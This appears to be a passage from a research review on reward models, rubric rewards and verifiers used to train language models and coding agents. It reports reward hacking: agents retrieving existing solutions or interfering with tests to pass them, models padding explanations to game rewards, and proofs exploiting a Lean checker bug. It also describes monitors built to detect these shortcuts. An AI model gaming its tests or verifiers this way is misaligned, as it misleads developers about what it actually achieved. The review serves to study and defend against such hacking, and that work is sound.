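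The square-root formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak reward for the smallest reward model. Plain log M explained 99.0%, but fitted significantly worse for the two larger models. The choice between them matters little to a developer, since log M only doubles over this range. A more important limitation is that a model, not people, made the comparisons. The optimisation also only selected or reweighted existing answers, so the formula is untested for a model in training.

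### Four verifiers for coding agents

The Qwen Team studied rewards for models that were being trained. It judged verifiers on scalability, faithfulness to the user's intention and robustness to manipulation. No verifier did well on all three, so the team used a different one for each kind of task.

| Task | Verifier | Main weakness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | Tests, with a monitor of the agent's behaviour | Agents passed tests by illegitimate means | Clean solutions rose from 40.22% to 60.53% |
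| Building web pages | A judge that sees a recording of the page in use | Its fixed list of actions is less flexible than a person's | Score in human evaluation rose from 78 to 84 |
| Everyday coding | Users' replies to the agent | Only 3.5% of replies were positive | 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified bugs fixed, against 54.2% with ordinary fine-tuning |
| Writing whole projects | An agent that inspects and runs the project | It sometimes repaired the code before grading it | Benchmark score of 23.5, against 21.6 with randomly chosen training data |

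When models were trained to write web pages, judges given only the code and screenshots rewarded longer code, and the models learned to write more of it. A judge given the results of software clicking through the page avoided this problem.

The bug-fixing experiment gives the clearest measure of reward hacking. An automated judge first removed tasks with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match them. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two benchmarks and left results on a third benchmark about the same. But passing even good tests doesn't show whether an agent worked out a solution or found an existing one. In one set of runs, agents retrieved solution material in 4% of cases, and 72% of those cases passed the tests, compared with 60% overall. A reward based on tests alone would therefore encourage agents to look for existing solutions.

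The monitor reads the record of each run and lowers the reward for suspicious behaviour, such as retrieving solutions or interfering with tests. After each stage of training, an AI reviewer checks a sample of runs for new kinds of shortcut and adds them to the monitor's list. The table shows averages over three benchmarks.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests and not flagged (clean) | 40.22% | 60.53% |
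| Passed the tests but flagged (hacked) | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell by almost 8 points, so a developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the worse agent.

*The Verification Horizon* credits both the task filter and the monitor for these figures, but the comparison behind them adds only the monitor. The same monitor was also used to label solutions as clean, so any shortcut it missed counts as a success. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, describes a stricter test that scores an agent first with the verifier from its training and then with a panel of verifiers it never trained against. An agent that has only learned to satisfy its own verifier will fail the panel's test.

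### Do rubric rewards improve open-ended work?

Rubric scores can serve as a reward where tests aren't available, and several studies from 2026 report gains from training this way. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), training on about 1,000 examples with expert-written rubrics raised a model's score by 8.4 points on AdvancedIF, a separate test of instruction following. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* reports that models with 8 billion parameters beat all baselines on research and expert-reasoning tasks after training on 1,000 to 3,000 examples.

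Better rubrics can also keep a model learning for longer. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) found that a small Qwen model's training reward rose by 150% to 160% with an improved method of writing rubrics, compared with 10% to 20% with earlier methods. A rising training reward could be a sign of hacking, so the paper's gains on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, are better evidence.

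Other results are mixed. A small run with *Autorubric* cost only about $12 in judge fees, but the rubric score fell again after the third pass through the data, and the gains on a separate benchmark weren't statistically significant. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a model that got better at open-ended writing after rubric training but worse at following instructions. Combining rubrics with checks that a program can run improved the same base model on every benchmark tested.

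The strongest evidence against rubric rewards comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger, more expensive one (GPT-OSS-120B) to apply the rubrics. At regular intervals, they measured how many of the criteria newly marked as met by the training judge were unanimously rejected by a panel of three leading models.

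With the weak judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the science questions. The weak judge typically accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, did not state the required point, or only addressed the right topic. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked after 200 training steps and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

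A better judge couldn't fix flaws in the rubrics. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when comparing with rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when comparing without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for accuracy and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

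One likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% for being correct or leaving something out. The trained model's answers got longer and contained more false claims. Judge models are known to favour longer answers, but that bias would have helped the trained model, so it is unlikely to explain why the panel preferred the original answers.

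Mahmoud and colleagues ran each main configuration only once, and their panel consists of models that may share blind spots. Their training rubrics also came from an automated method. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* cites an accuracy gap of about 27 points between human-written and model-written rubrics, which might explain some of the difference between the studies. But HealthBench's physician-written rubrics also put 76% of their weight on including content. Rubric rewards seem to work better when users' requirements are easy to list, as in following explicit instructions, than when a good answer depends on accuracy and restraint.

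### Does any fixed reward stay effective?

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves. Its monitoring experiment supports this only partly, because it compares a regularly updated monitor with no monitor. A comparison with a fixed monitor would show how much the updates contributed.

An agent can improve through a larger model or more training, and the evidence of harm is stronger for more training. Gao and colleagues optimised models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The true reward peaked at nearly the same distance for both, and the gap between measured and true reward was about the same. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the share of rejected credits again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points. In both studies, the harm grew with the amount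 of optimisation but not noticeably with model size. However, each study used models from a single family, and the earlier finding that stronger generators make subtler mistakes is a reason to expect ability to have some effect.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the reward is exact. They used rules that allow or block a software agent's action depending on features such as the tool and the user's role. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can work out exactly which features determine each decision. A 4-billion-parameter model had to state the decision and cite the features behind it. After initial training, its explanations scored 0.731 on the exact measure. The researchers then trained the model for 150 steps against different rewards.

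| Reward used in training | Final score on that reward | Final score on the exact measure |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Are the cited features enough to settle the decision? | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Does the explanation include the relevant features? | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Is the decision right? | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The exact reward improved the explanations. The figure is an average of two runs, 0.838 and 0.905. The next two rewards had no penalty for citing irrelevant features, so the model padded its explanations with them. The last reward failed because the model's decisions were already right. Every attempt earned the full reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

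Some imperfect rewards did no clear harm, including a judge model and a reward that confused closely related features. In ten further comparisons with different models and settings, the reward in the second row always led to a lower exact score than exact training did. The size of the drop varied, and it was clear in seven of the ten. The models were small, the task was narrow and the runs lasted only 150 steps, but the results show that a fixed reward doesn't have to become misleading.

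Even with an exact reward, a model learns nothing from a task when all its attempts succeed or all of them fail. The tasks therefore have to get harder as the model improves, even if the checker stays the same. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), which trains a model to write Lean proofs, stops using a problem once every attempt has solved it in two or more consecutive rounds, and keeps unsolved problems for later rounds.

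The software around a proof checker also has to be sound. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug that let older versions of Lean report success for a proof that had skipped the kernel's normal check. At least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, relied on the bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it. LongCat-Flash-Prover's developers also check that each proof establishes the assigned theorem, not an altered one.

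The Qwen Team's claim is too strong for proof checkers, except in the occasional case where the checker has a bug. It is more convincing for rubrics, judge models and tests that cover only part of what the user wants.

### What does updating the verifier cost?

The usual remedy for over-optimisation is to collect new judgements on the model's latest answers and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit under simplifying assumptions. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the true reward rises by

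βd log k.

Going from one round to ten adds 2.3βd, but adding another 2.3βd takes a hundred rounds in total. Updates don't help with the part of the problem that α captures, such as independent noise in the scores. The formula also assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, although later rounds start from a better model with less left to gain.

Updating the reward model has another advantage that this formula doesn't show. The limit that Aouad and colleagues derived applies when a developer chooses comparisons in advance, without knowing which answers are good. A developer who updates the reward model can collect comparisons on the answers the agent now produces, where mistakes matter most. How much this improves on the square root of log M is an open question.

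The most obvious burden is making new judgements. The Qwen Team's monitor needed an AI reviewer to read sampled runs after every stage of training. Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three leading models grade answers to 300 prompts at every checkpoint to find out whether the reward was still working. They also found a warning sign that takes less work to check, which compares how likely the model is to write the same answer with and without the rubric in front of it. A shrinking difference means the model has absorbed the rubric's criteria. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. The training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it.

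Some precautions take even less effort. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues tested each reward on pairs of explanations with known true scores, and counted how often the worse one received the higher reward. This happened 50% of the time with the reward based only on the decision, which is no better than chance, and 21% of the time with the reward based on whether the cited features were enough. The test requires examples whose true quality the developer already knows. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on a simple template that satisfies the whole rubric.

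An update can also make a verifier worse. When the Qwen Team refined the instructions for the agent that grades whole projects, the agent's success rate at picking the best of up to four projects rose from 57.9% to 67.4% over the first four versions. A fifth version with more detailed rules lowered it to 59.6%. The team noticed because it had the original test suites for comparison. It leaves building an evaluator that improves along with the generator to future work.

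Generating tasks and feedback automatically doesn't remove the need for such a reference. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that when models train on problems they set themselves, a program interpreter, a stored answer, a majority vote or something similar still has to decide which attempts count as successes. It also recommends reporting which verifier version produced each result. If the agent's score rises after an update, the agent may have improved or the new verifier may be more lenient, and the developer has to rescore the old answers to find out.
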